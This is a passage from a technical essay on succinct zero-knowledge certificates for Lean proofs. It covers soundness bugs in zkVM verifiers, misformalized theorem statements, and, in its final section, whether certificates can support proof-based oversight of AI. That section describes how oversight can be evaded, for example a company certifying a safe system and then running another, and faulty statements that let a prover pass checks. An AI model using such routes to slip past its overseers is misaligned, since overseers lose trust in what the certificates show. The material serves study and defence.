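Six teams made the same mistake even though security researchers had warned about it for years. OtterSec points out that academic papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, in which the verifier sends the questions, and leave the programmer to work out what to hash. Large systems also have several layers, and the author of each layer may assume that another layer includes the missing value. Hashing also slows proving, so programmers have a reason to leave out values that seem harmless to omit.

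Ordinary testing rarely finds such faults because it uses an honest prover. An invalid Lean proof is a file, so the Arena can collect 97 of them and give them to every checker. To test a certificate verifier the same way, someone has to write a prover that cheats.

*Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that automates part of this. The tool alters one value during an otherwise honest proving run, such as the result of an addition, and gives the certificate to an unmodified verifier. If the verifier accepts a false result, the constraints do not exclude it. The tool reproduced a known fault in RISC Zero that let a prover misreport what the program had read from memory. In a proof checker, a false reading could make an unproved lemma appear in the table of theorems already admitted, and the checker could then accept an invalid proof. RISC Zero's developers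 have since fixed the fault.

The tool also runs the same programs on several zkVMs and compares the results with a reference simulator. This revealed seven new faults in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. In one test, the first four bytes of a block of memory were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the program tried to read four bytes starting from the second. OpenVM returned the first four instead. Its prover then did not certify the run, so no false certificate resulted, and the same was true of the other six faults. Some of the seven prevented the prover from certifying valid programs. If a fault of that kind occurred while certifying a formal proof, it would waste the prover's time but not mislead the verifier.

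Other faults can remain after the known ones are fixed. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes one found later in Jolt. The verifier failed to compare two values that should have been equal, and therefore accepted a certificate for a run that had never happened. Professional audits can also miss faults. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct, the company behind SP1, conceded that auditors "are not infallible" after a bug came to light in audited SP1 code.

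### Assumptions that could fail

Even a correctly programmed system can fail, because the mathematics behind it is partly conjecture. The security proof for the Fiat–Shamir transformation assumes an ideal random hash function. Until recently, the only protocols known to be insecure with every real hash function were artificial. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that the transformation can also fail for GKR, a standard protocol that several practical systems build on. Their attack needs a specially written computation, so it is less of a threat to a verifier who insists on a particular, published checker. But it means that a general security proof for such systems can't cover every program.

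STARKs rely on the security of hash functions and often on a conjecture about the low-degree test. If the prover writes down each polynomial at twice as many points as the trace has rows, the best general theorems show that each random reading reduces a cheating prover's chance of success by a factor of about 1.4, so reaching an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 200 readings. Many developers assumed a factor close to 2, which halves the number of readings and makes certificates much smaller. In late 2025, several groups proved that the strongest versions of this conjecture are false. Their counterexamples don't by themselves give anyone a way to forge certificates. Weaker versions of the conjecture may still be true, and developers who don't want to rely on them can use more readings.

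Quantum computers threaten the shortest certificates most. PlonK and similar systems depend on the difficulty of elliptic-curve problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* explains that systems based only on hash functions could continue with larger parameters. In macroLean, the certificate of several megabytes relies on hash functions, while the 4-kilobyte one also relies on elliptic curves. Google's certificate relies on them too, so the kind of attack that Google used it to announce could one day make such certificates easy to forge.

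People use theorems for centuries, so they may still need a certificate after the cryptographic assumption behind it has failed. If the assumption fails in 2050, a certificate from 2026 will be good evidence only if a reliable record shows that it existed before the failure. A kernel will still be able to check a stored Lean proof, because that check does not depend on the assumption.

### Verifying the proof systems

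Developers of proof systems can use proof assistants on their own software, which is a good reply to the list of faults. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims for bug-free zkVMs by 2027, according to Chaliasos and colleagues. The project includes ArkLib, an unfinished Lean library of machine-checked security proofs for the protocols inside these systems.

RISC Zero and the security company Veridise have used an automated tool, Picus, to prove that parts of RISC Zero's circuits are deterministic, meaning that the inputs allow only one output. Such a proof attempt would have exposed the faulty addition circuit above, in which 2 + 2 could equal either 4 or 5. Determinism doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. Succinct and the company Nethermind proved a stronger result for the core of SP1 Hypercube, a recent version of SP1. They showed that if the constraints for a processor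 instruction hold, the instruction was carried out as the RISC-V specification requires.

Succinct and Nethermind didn't try to prove the converse, that the prover can certify every correct run. A fault of this kind remained, in which a valid jump instruction made the prover crash or the verifier reject the certificate. For someone who only wants to avoid accepting a false theorem, they were right to prove first that every certified run is correct.

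The unverified parts around a verified circuit are a greater danger. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found three faults in the Fiat–Shamir code of a system whose circuits had formal proofs. One of them let a prover reuse an old certificate for a different claim. To rule out such faults, the proofs must cover the circuits, the protocol, the hashing and the verifier program, and show that these parts fit together. No zkVM or Lean certificate system described here has such a proof.

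Even a complete proof would assume that hash collisions are hard to find, which nobody knows how to prove (doing so would also settle whether P equals NP). The trusted base would usually also include the verifier's hardware and the compiler for its program.

Lean's kernel would have to check the proofs about the system, but anyone who accepts certificates for Lean theorems already trusts Lean's logic and a checker for it. Someone has to run that check in full. A verifier with too little memory to do so would have to trust someone else's result, because a certificate from the same system would assume what it was supposed to show.

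## The statement, which neither method checks

Neither a kernel nor a certificate checks whether the statement is the intended one, so a valid proof of the wrong statement passes either check. One wrong term in a definition can cause this, even if the line that states the theorem looks correct.

### One changed premise

Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. The Collatz conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. From 3, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Laufer and colleagues used the conjecture as an example in 2024, when it had no known proof. This version adapts their Lean definition:

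```
inductive Collatz : ℕ → Prop
  | zero : Collatz 0
  | one  : Collatz 1
  | even : ∀ n : ℕ, Collatz n → Collatz (2 * n)
  | odd  : ∀ n : ℕ, Collatz (6 * n + 4) → Collatz (2 * n + 1)

theorem collatz_conjecture : ∀ n : ℕ, Collatz n
```

The definition lists the ways a number can get the property `Collatz`. The numbers 0 and 1 have it from the start. If n has it, so does 2n, because halving 2n gives n. Every odd number has the form 2n + 1, and the step for odd numbers turns 2n + 1 into 3(2n + 1) + 1 = 6n + 4. So 2n + 1 has the property if 6n + 4 does.

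Suppose someone replaces `6 * n + 4` with `n`. The theorem line stays the same, but the theorem is now easy to prove by induction. Every number above 1 is 2n or 2n + 1 for some smaller n, so it has the property if all smaller numbers do. For 27, four applications of the rules are enough, by way of 3, 6 and 13. Under the correct definition, 27 needs 111, and its sequence climbs to 9,232 on the way to 1.

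The kernel accepts the easy proof because it is a correct proof about the property as defined, and a certificate of that kernel run is also genuine.

A mistake can also make the formal statement easy to disprove. Without the line for 0, the only way to derive the property for 0 would be from 0 itself, since 0 = 2 × 0. So 0 would lack the property, and an AI system could "disprove" the conjecture with a proof that the kernel accepts.

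People who can see the proof can use its length as a clue that the formal statement may be wrong, because a famous conjecture shouldn't have a ten-line proof. A zero-knowledge certificate hides that clue. In zkPi, the certificate is 240 bytes long whether the proof has ten lines or ten thousand.

### What someone has to read

To trust a theorem, someone has to read its statement, the axioms, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The proofs don't need to be read, because the kernel has checked them.

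*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that picks out this reading list. Its algorithm, Lean Compass, starts from a chosen theorem. From any theorem, it follows the names in the statement but not those in the proof. From a definition, it also follows the names in the body, because the body determines what the definition means. It adds every axiom in the project and stops at Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which Yanahama and Sannai assume to be correct. For a Collatz proof with fifty lemmas, the list would have two items, the theorem and the definition of `Collatz`.

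They tested the tool on six projects, and the table shows some of the results. The second column counts the project's own declarations that the theorem or its proof depends on. The third counts those left to read, including the theorem itself.

| Theorem | Declarations | Left to read |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
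| An intermediate result in the Carleson project | 1,193 | 105 |
| Main theorem of the Brownian motion project | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result about the XMSS signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

In the three projects with the longest proofs, the tool removed 94 to 99% of the declarations on average. For XMSS, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, it removed only 27%. A theorem about prime numbers uses definitions already in the library, whereas a theorem about a signature scheme has to include a definition of the scheme. Companies that want to keep proofs secret are mostly interested in software and protocols, so the statements behind their certificates will often be long.

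The number of declarations is only a rough guide to the work, as Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge. Even a short line can mislead. For example, if an author writes 3/2 without specifying the type of number, Lean treats it as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1.

The theorems that Laufer and colleagues used to time zkPi have their own definitions of basic arithmetic, so a verifier has to read those definitions and can't rely on the library's.

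The error can also be in the informal text. Laufer and colleagues describe the pigeonhole principle as putting n pigeons into n + 1 holes, which is enough holes for every pigeon to have its own. Their Lean theorem correctly states that, given a list of the number of pigeons in each hole, if the numbers add up to more than the length of the list, at least one of them is greater than 1.

### From a hash to a text

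A certificate can make it harder to know which statement the kernel checked, though in zkPi the verifier has the theorem and the inductive definitions in full. Laufer and colleagues count this as a small loss of privacy, because it reveals which inductive definitions the proof uses. For Collatz, the verifier needs this information, because one of those definitions contains the rule for odd numbers.

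In macroLean's certificates, a short value that Wang and colleagues call the theorem anchor takes the place of the statement. It prevents a prover from passing off a certificate for one theorem as a certificate for another. But nobody can tell from the anchor what the theorem is. To connect it to a text that a person has read, someone has to

1. obtain the Lean source of the statement and its definitions,
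2. read them,
3. elaborate and export them with a trusted copy of Lean, and
4. compute the anchor from the result and compare it with the one in the certificate.

A smart contract or a brake controller can't carry out the first three steps, so it has to store an anchor that somebody else computed. With the certificate, it doesn't have to trust whoever ran the kernel, but it still has to trust whoever chose the anchor.

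The verifier also has to know what the anchor covers. Wang and colleagues don't specify how it handles definitions. If it covered only the line `∀ n : ℕ, Collatz n`, and not the definition of `Collatz`, the correct and altered versions would have the same anchor. The certificate also includes a hash of the entire input file, which would differ between the two versions. But a verifier who isn't allowed to see the file can't tell from the hash which definition it contains.

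A safer anchor would replace each name in the statement with a hash of its definition, computed from the definition's content and the hashes of any definitions it uses. Changing the rule for odd numbers would then change the hash of `Collatz`, and so the anchor. *Ix* already identifies definitions by hashes of their content.

The disadvantage is that harmless changes also alter the anchor. If Mathlib's developers rewrite a definition in an equivalent form, the same line of source will have a new anchor, and older certificates will no longer match it. The verifier therefore has to keep the exact version of the library that the certificate was made for.

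### How often statements are wrong

Misformalizations are hard to count because someone has to compare each statement with its source. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 197 versions of formal statements from 18 Lean projects, including work on Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each one matched its informal source, and a person decided the cases where its judgment was uncertain. Together they classed 110 of the 197 (56%) as mismatches.

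That figure is not an error rate for Lean projects. Qiu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for statements that someone seemed to have repaired or withdrawn, so they were bound to find many mistakes. They also counted statements stronger than the source, which do not harm a verifier.

The sample is more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes people and AI systems make. By a provisional classification, 48 of the mismatches involved the conditions under which the theorem applies, 30 a formula or a numerical bound, 26 a missing property or part of the conclusion, 22 the wrong mathematical object, and 8 the order or scope of "for all" and "there exists". (Some had more than one fault.)

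One example is a theorem in FormalSLT, a project on the theory of machine learning. The theorem is about a random process similar to a series of fair bets, where the expected gain from each bet is zero given everything known beforehand, and the actual gain becomes known only afterwards. An early version of the Lean definition required the gain to be known beforehand as well. A gain that is already known and has an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to bets that never win or lose anything. The kernel accepted the proof because it was valid for the definition as written. The developers later corrected the definition in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

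Benchmarks have similar faults. Qiu and colleagues cite two audits of collections of formal problems, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* and *Ground False*. The second audit led to a repaired version of the collection it covered. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2025 report of many misformalizations of the Erdős problems, a well-known set of open questions. The faults included mixed-up variables, missing assumptions that a mathematician would take for granted, and reformulations that changed the problem.

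None of this shows what proportion of AI-written statements are wrong, but even a low proportion would outweigh the risk of a checking error. If one statement in a thousand were wrong, reducing the chance of a checking error from one in a million to one in 10⁶⁸ would barely change the overall risk.

### AI reviewers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether language models can find the mismatches. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the 197 statements correctly when given only a simple instruction. It found 81% of the mismatches, and the reported figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 14% of the correct statements. With a longer prompt that asked for a structured comparison, it found 93% of the mismatches but wrongly flagged about 46% of the correct statements.

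Suppose a project has 1,000 statements and 50 of them are wrong. At these rates, the model with the simple instruction would flag about 40 of the 50 wrong statements and about 133 correct ones. With the longer prompt, it would flag about 46 wrong statements and about 436 correct ones. Either way, a person would have fewer statements to read, but some mistakes would go unflagged.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. One mismatch was in ArkLib, the Lean library of security proofs for the protocols inside zkVMs. It concerned the sum-check protocol, which tests a claimed sum one variable at a time. The source requires a number system in which subtraction is always possible, but the Lean version omitted this requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the Lean version for other reasons and claimed that the remaining conditions guarantee subtraction. That claim is false, because the conditions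 hold in a system with only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 defined as 1, where nothing added to 1 gives 0. The omission shows that machine-checked proofs about certificates need human readers too, though it doesn't show that the protocol is insecure.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI has said it will add more, and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

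Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of main results have a formalization. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, count Lean projects for 173 manuscripts, about a quarter of the total. The two figures probably differ because several manuscripts can be about one main result. The Techno-Science article also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

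These press reports don't identify anyone who compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. For ten earlier results, published in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

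Shen and colleagues used an AI reviewer to compare 201 main theorems from the 173 projects with their informal descriptions. They took the descriptions mostly from comments in the Lean files, and nobody had independently checked those comments against the manuscripts. The review is preliminary and they report no error rate, but they describe one clear mismatch in detail.

The manuscript claims that a two-dimensional simplicial complex with certain properties exists. A simplicial complex is a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and a two-dimensional one may contain triangles but no solid pieces. The Lean theorem is the single line `theorem main : MainStatement`. `MainStatement` relies on a definition, `FiniteComplex`, with two fields. The first, `n`, is the number of corner points, though a hurried reader might mistake it for the dimension.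 The second specifies which sets of corners are filled in. Neither these fields nor the other conditions limit the complex to two dimensions. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the manuscript's claim, and a solid example would satisfy it.

OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, it focused on details of the proof and reported that the theorem matched the manuscript. Their extraction tool, LeanTrace, which works much like Lean Compass, reduced the relevant part of the project from 4,550 declarations to 24.

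For the median OpenAI theorem, LeanTrace left 17 declarations to review besides the theorem itself. The middle half of the theorems had between 7 and 38, and the maximum across all of them was 1,041. If a mathematician needed five minutes for each declaration, the median theorem would take about an hour and a half to review. Lean's official kernel checks the whole Navier–Stokes file in 11 minutes. For results like these, the reading is likely to take longer than the full check, and a certificate would not shorten the reading.

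### Audit documents and trusted statement files

Developers can make the reading easier, as Succinct did for VEIL, a method for adding zero-knowledge to proof systems. VEIL's security depends on about 30 pages of mathematics that had not been peer reviewed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the Lean statements and proofs under human supervision. The work revealed an error in the VEIL paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of zero-knowledge for one protocol than the protocol has.

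The proofs needed little human attention, since Lean rejects a faulty proof. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Claude often confused "for every x there is a y" with "there is one y that works for every x". It also defined cheating provers who lacked some of the information they would have gathered in earlier rounds of the protocol. A theorem about such provers can have a valid proof, but it gives no protection against a cheater who has that information.

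Dalal notes that to check the statement of a simple theorem, a reader has to read only a few lines, while a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean. He still found checking the statement much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. In total, people spent one to two times as long on the formalization as on writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times.

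Dalal, Hemo and colleagues (*VEIL*) then published an audit document that sets out 18 theorems with the definitions and assumptions behind them. A reader can open the Lean text next to the English and point at a name to see its definition. The Lean text defines each response of a cheating prover as a function of the challenges the prover has already seen, so a missing challenge shows up as a missing input. The team warns that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper, and that people must audit this themselves. Dalal reports that the team found most of the mistakes only after building the audit tool, and he recommends writing statements and definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the AI.

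Once someone has reviewed a statement and saved it in a trusted file, Lean's comparator tool can check that a prover hasn't changed it. If the trusted file contains the correct Collatz definition, comparator will reject a proof about the altered one. But if the trusted file imports the definition from the prover's files, comparator won't catch the change, because both sides use the same altered definition.

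OpenAI's August release included a folder of such files for comparator, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (the "certificate" is an ordinary Lean proof). It also lists twelve main theorems with their exact names, files and axioms, so a reader knows where to start. But OpenAI supplied both the statement files and the proofs, so a cautious user should read the statement files first or write new ones.

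A kernel can help check the meaning of a definition if two people write the definition independently and one of them then proves in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. A mistake would go unnoticed only if both had made it. For Collatz, the second version could define the step directly and say that the property holds for 0 and for every number from which repeating the step eventually gives 1. It is easy to prove this version equivalent to the correct rules. With the altered rule, the first version holds for every number, so proving the equivalence would mean proving the Collatz conjecture itself. Anyone who tried would soon notice that something was wrong.

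### Short, settled statements

Some statements need hardly any of this work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean:

```
∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and comparisons. Their definitions come from the library, where so many other theorems depend on them that a mistake would be hard to miss. Mistakes in the line that states the theorem are also easy to spot. If the condition n > 2 were missing, then 3² + 4² = 5² would be a counterexample, and if a ≠ 0 were missing, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be one.

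The prime number theorem is similar. For six of the eight theorems that Yanahama and Sannai tested in that project, a reader had to review only the theorem itself, and for the other two, the theorem and one more declaration. The largest SAT proofs, such as the one about Pythagorean triples, also prove claims that can be stated in a sentence. In all these cases, a person can review the statement in minutes, however long the proof is.

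Even a short theorem can leave out properties that matter, especially for software. *Why Lean?*, a set of notes on formal verification, describes lean-zip, a data-compression library that Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, wrote with AI assistance. Its main theorem is that compressing any input under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also satisfy a theorem of this form. Users also expect the compressed file to be smaller and other programs to be able to open it, but the theorem doesn't establish either.

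When mathematicians agree on the formal statement, they need to review it only once. Someone can publish its text with its anchor, and anyone can compare later certificates with that anchor, even if they can't run Lean. Prize organizers could fix both the text and the anchor before anyone submits a proof. A prover who wanted to keep the proof secret could then convince them with a certificate, and they would know exactly which theorem it was for.

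## Whether certificates close a gap in the oversight of AI

As AI systems become more capable, the people supervising them are less able to judge their work by redoing it. Formal proofs seem suited to this problem because a small checker can verify what a much stronger prover has found, as the reliable PC of 1991 was supposed to monitor a herd of supercomputers. Several groups have proposed using proofs to oversee AI, but in the best-known plans the overseer checks the proofs in full.

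### What the proposals ask for

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Drones, DNA synthesizers and other dangerous devices would also require a proof before acting. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but people would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs because no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They also argue that checking takes little computation, citing a 300-line Metamath checker in Python whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs have a minor role in the plan. They would protect private data and be one of several kinds of evidence that a device could check.

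*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of plans with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides "an auditable proof certificate" that the system meets the specification according to the world model. (Where no full proof is available, the paper also accepts a proven limit on the probability of failure.) This certificate is an ordinary proof. The paper says that a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people need to understand only that code, not the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the same plan through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up.

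*Ix* calls for succinct certificates of Lean checks, but the uses it lists are software distribution, operating systems and blockchains, not the oversight of AI. Berrang and colleagues come closer, describing formal verification as a promising way to assure the safety of AI systems. They want zero-knowledge certificates because companies will resist showing their designs to regulators.

Other cryptographers certify the AI system's own computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites work on proving in zero knowledge that a neural network produced a given output, or that a training run took place as claimed. Such a certificate shows which computation took place, but the output could still be false or harmful.

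### The argument for certificates

The case for overseeing AI with succinct certificates of proof checks would go as follows.

1. The overseer can state what it cares about as a theorem.
2. The AI system can prove the theorem.
3. The overseer can't run a full check of the proof.
4. The overseer can verify a certificate and knows what the statement means.
5. Certificates therefore give the overseer assurance that it could not get otherwise.

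The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same overseer and the same theorem. Each premise is true in some cases, but the conditions that make one true often make another false.

### Stating safety as a theorem

Premise 1 is most plausible for software, where some properties can be specified without a model of human beings. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from one language to another, where the theorem is that both versions behave the same way.

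Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

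The sharpest dispute is about DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine an AI system whose biochemical designs are all "provably safe for humans". Dickson argues that proving this for a new virus would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposal is narrower, and quoted Dalrymple and colleagues, who speak of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

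Both sides are right, but about different theorems. One could feasibly prove that a synthesizer's software checks every order against a list of forbidden sequences. That theorem doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The broader theorem would cover them, but nobody knows how to state it in terms of known biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such objections that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem,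 because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. The formula supports his argument, since if the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, it makes no practical difference whether the proof check has an error probability of zero or 10⁻⁶⁰.

Modelling people is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a whole set of possible human behaviours, and that the proof should hold for all of them. This is sound if the set includes everything people might do. But if a model lets other drivers swerve in any direction at any moment, no proof can show that a self-driving car's route is free of collisions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, answers several critics. A reader asked in a comment how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system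 won't exploit it. Another comment calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof of safety would remain relevant "when physics next gets revised". In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. That may be true, but known physics doesn't give us a usable model of a cell or a crowd.

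One commenter in the discussion accepts that a program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but asks how its author could specify that it won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Omohundro's general answer is to design systems so that people can verify them. In this case, that would mean proving that the server withstands any series of requests, instead of proving that each program is harmless. This theorem is much easier to state, but the approach requires replacing a great deal of existing software. He expects the transition to be very challenging.

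### Proving the theorem

The evidence for premise 2 is much stronger than it was in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI system that proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems. AI systems have since written Lean proofs of major new results. If a theorem about ordinary mathematics or a well-designed program has a fairly short proof, it is now reasonable to expect an AI system to find one.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. By the theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length. A device with 300 bits of memory has up to 2³⁰⁰ possible states, and nobody could write out a proof that goes through them one by one.

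Hatfield-Dodds thinks theorems about today's AI models are out of reach. Even a small model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat these parameters as exact numbers may also be wrong about the real system, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

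Tegmark and Omohundro want networks to discover algorithms and AI systems to rewrite them as ordinary, verifiable code, so that nothing has to be proved about the networks themselves. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add. A proof then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match neural networks at the tasks they do best.

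Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for proving that the system's output is safe. A program or a plan is usually far smaller than the model that wrote it, and the model can remain a black box. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a tool which only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its answers to a robot. If the robot executes only commands that come with a proof, the proofs still cover what it does. Someone must still state as a theorem what makes a command safe, which is the difficulty in premise 1.

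### Checking the proof and reading the statement

The main proposals for proof-based oversight contradict premise 3. They recommend proofs because anyone can check them with little computation, and if that is true, the overseer doesn't need a succinct certificate. The measurements mostly support this, since the fastest Lean checker can check all of Mathlib in about a minute.

Some short Lean proofs take a very long time to check, but the overseer can set a time limit and leave the AI system to find a proof that meets it. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when every known proof of the theorem records an enormous search, or when the overseer isn't allowed to see the proof.

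Premise 4 is true if people write the statement themselves and use it many times, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend. But it conflicts with premise 1. A theorem about harm in the real world has to include a world model and a definition of harm, so the statement gets longer as it gets closer to what the overseer cares about. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would give, and they place those that use neural networks to recognize human concepts around the middle. Such a specification might define an injured person as anyone for whom a certain network outputs 1. A kernel can check a proof about that definition, but a person who looks up the definition will find millions of network weights.

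Certificates also weaken the main reason for relying on proofs, because they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In AI oversight, the prover may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) questions whether oversight should depend on such assumptions. It cites recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would lead to a faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind the shortest certificates.

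### A regulator with an ordinary computer

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with the approval of new drugs, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell its product. A regulator has enough time for a full check, since the official Lean kernel would take about 11 minutes if the proof were as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The regulator also has access to the proof, because the company has to show it.

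The regulator may not understand the statement. Its experts would have to read the world model and the specification and compare them with the product, which could take weeks. A certificate would save the 11 minutes but would not shorten that work. It could save more time if the proof recorded an exhaustive search of many terabytes, but making the certificate would then take an impractical amount of computation.

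### An inspector who may not see the code

This overseer can't see the company's code, and a zero-knowledge certificate can make up for that. The method of Berrang and colleagues, in which the company makes a cryptographic commitment to its secret system, already does this for small systems such as network protocols. The certificate closes a gap only if the company and the overseer can't agree on an auditor who may see the code.

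The certificate doesn't show that the committed system is the one the company uses. A company could commit to a safe version, get the certificate, and run something else. To rule this out, the inspector could demand a certificate for each output showing that the committed program produced it. For a large AI model, that would add proving work to every answer. Attested hardware would be faster, but the inspector would have to trust the chip.

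An inspector also learns little from a missing certificate. Berrang and colleagues point out that a system that fails to get one may still meet the requirement, because their method can't certify every correct system. A rule that banned all uncertified systems would therefore ban some safe ones.

### A program that must decide within milliseconds

Suppose an AI system controls a drone, and a small program must approve each command within 10 milliseconds. A certificate doesn't help the program meet this deadline, because someone has to make the certificate first. Even for the smallest Metamath file in Pi Squared's tests, the fastest zkVM took more than half a second to make one, and by then the drone would have needed dozens of further commands.

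A short ordinary proof would do better, since Lean checked a proof that addition is commutative in 2.6 milliseconds. But the AI system would still have to find a new proof for every command.

Proving a general rule in advance is more practical. The theorem might be that the drone can always stop in time if it is at least 10 metres from the nearest person and flying below a certain speed. During the flight, the program only has to compare two measurements with two limits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar monitors for self-driving cars, which would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. A critic replying to the position paper's defenders approves of monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. But the guarantee applies only while the theorem's assumptions hold, so monitoring is still needed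 to check them.

Certificates are more useful for slow actions. If a small controller has to approve new software once a month, the developer has plenty of time to make a certificate, and the controller may not have enough memory for a full check.

### A small AI model supervising a larger one

A small model can run a proof kernel as a tool without reading the proof, so it can check a formal proof as quickly as any other user. It has difficulty checking tasks whose correctness depends on something outside the computation, such as human judgment. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert would need a long time to check the report properly.

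Computer scientists call such an outside source of answers an oracle. An ordinary succinct argument can show that the report follows from a list of the expert's answers, but not that the expert would give those answers, because no equation connects a question to a person's opinion. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, therefore considers interactive proofs interesting for AI safety only if they "relativize", meaning they work with any oracle. Debate, in which two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, relativizes, but it assumes that one of the two systems is truthful.

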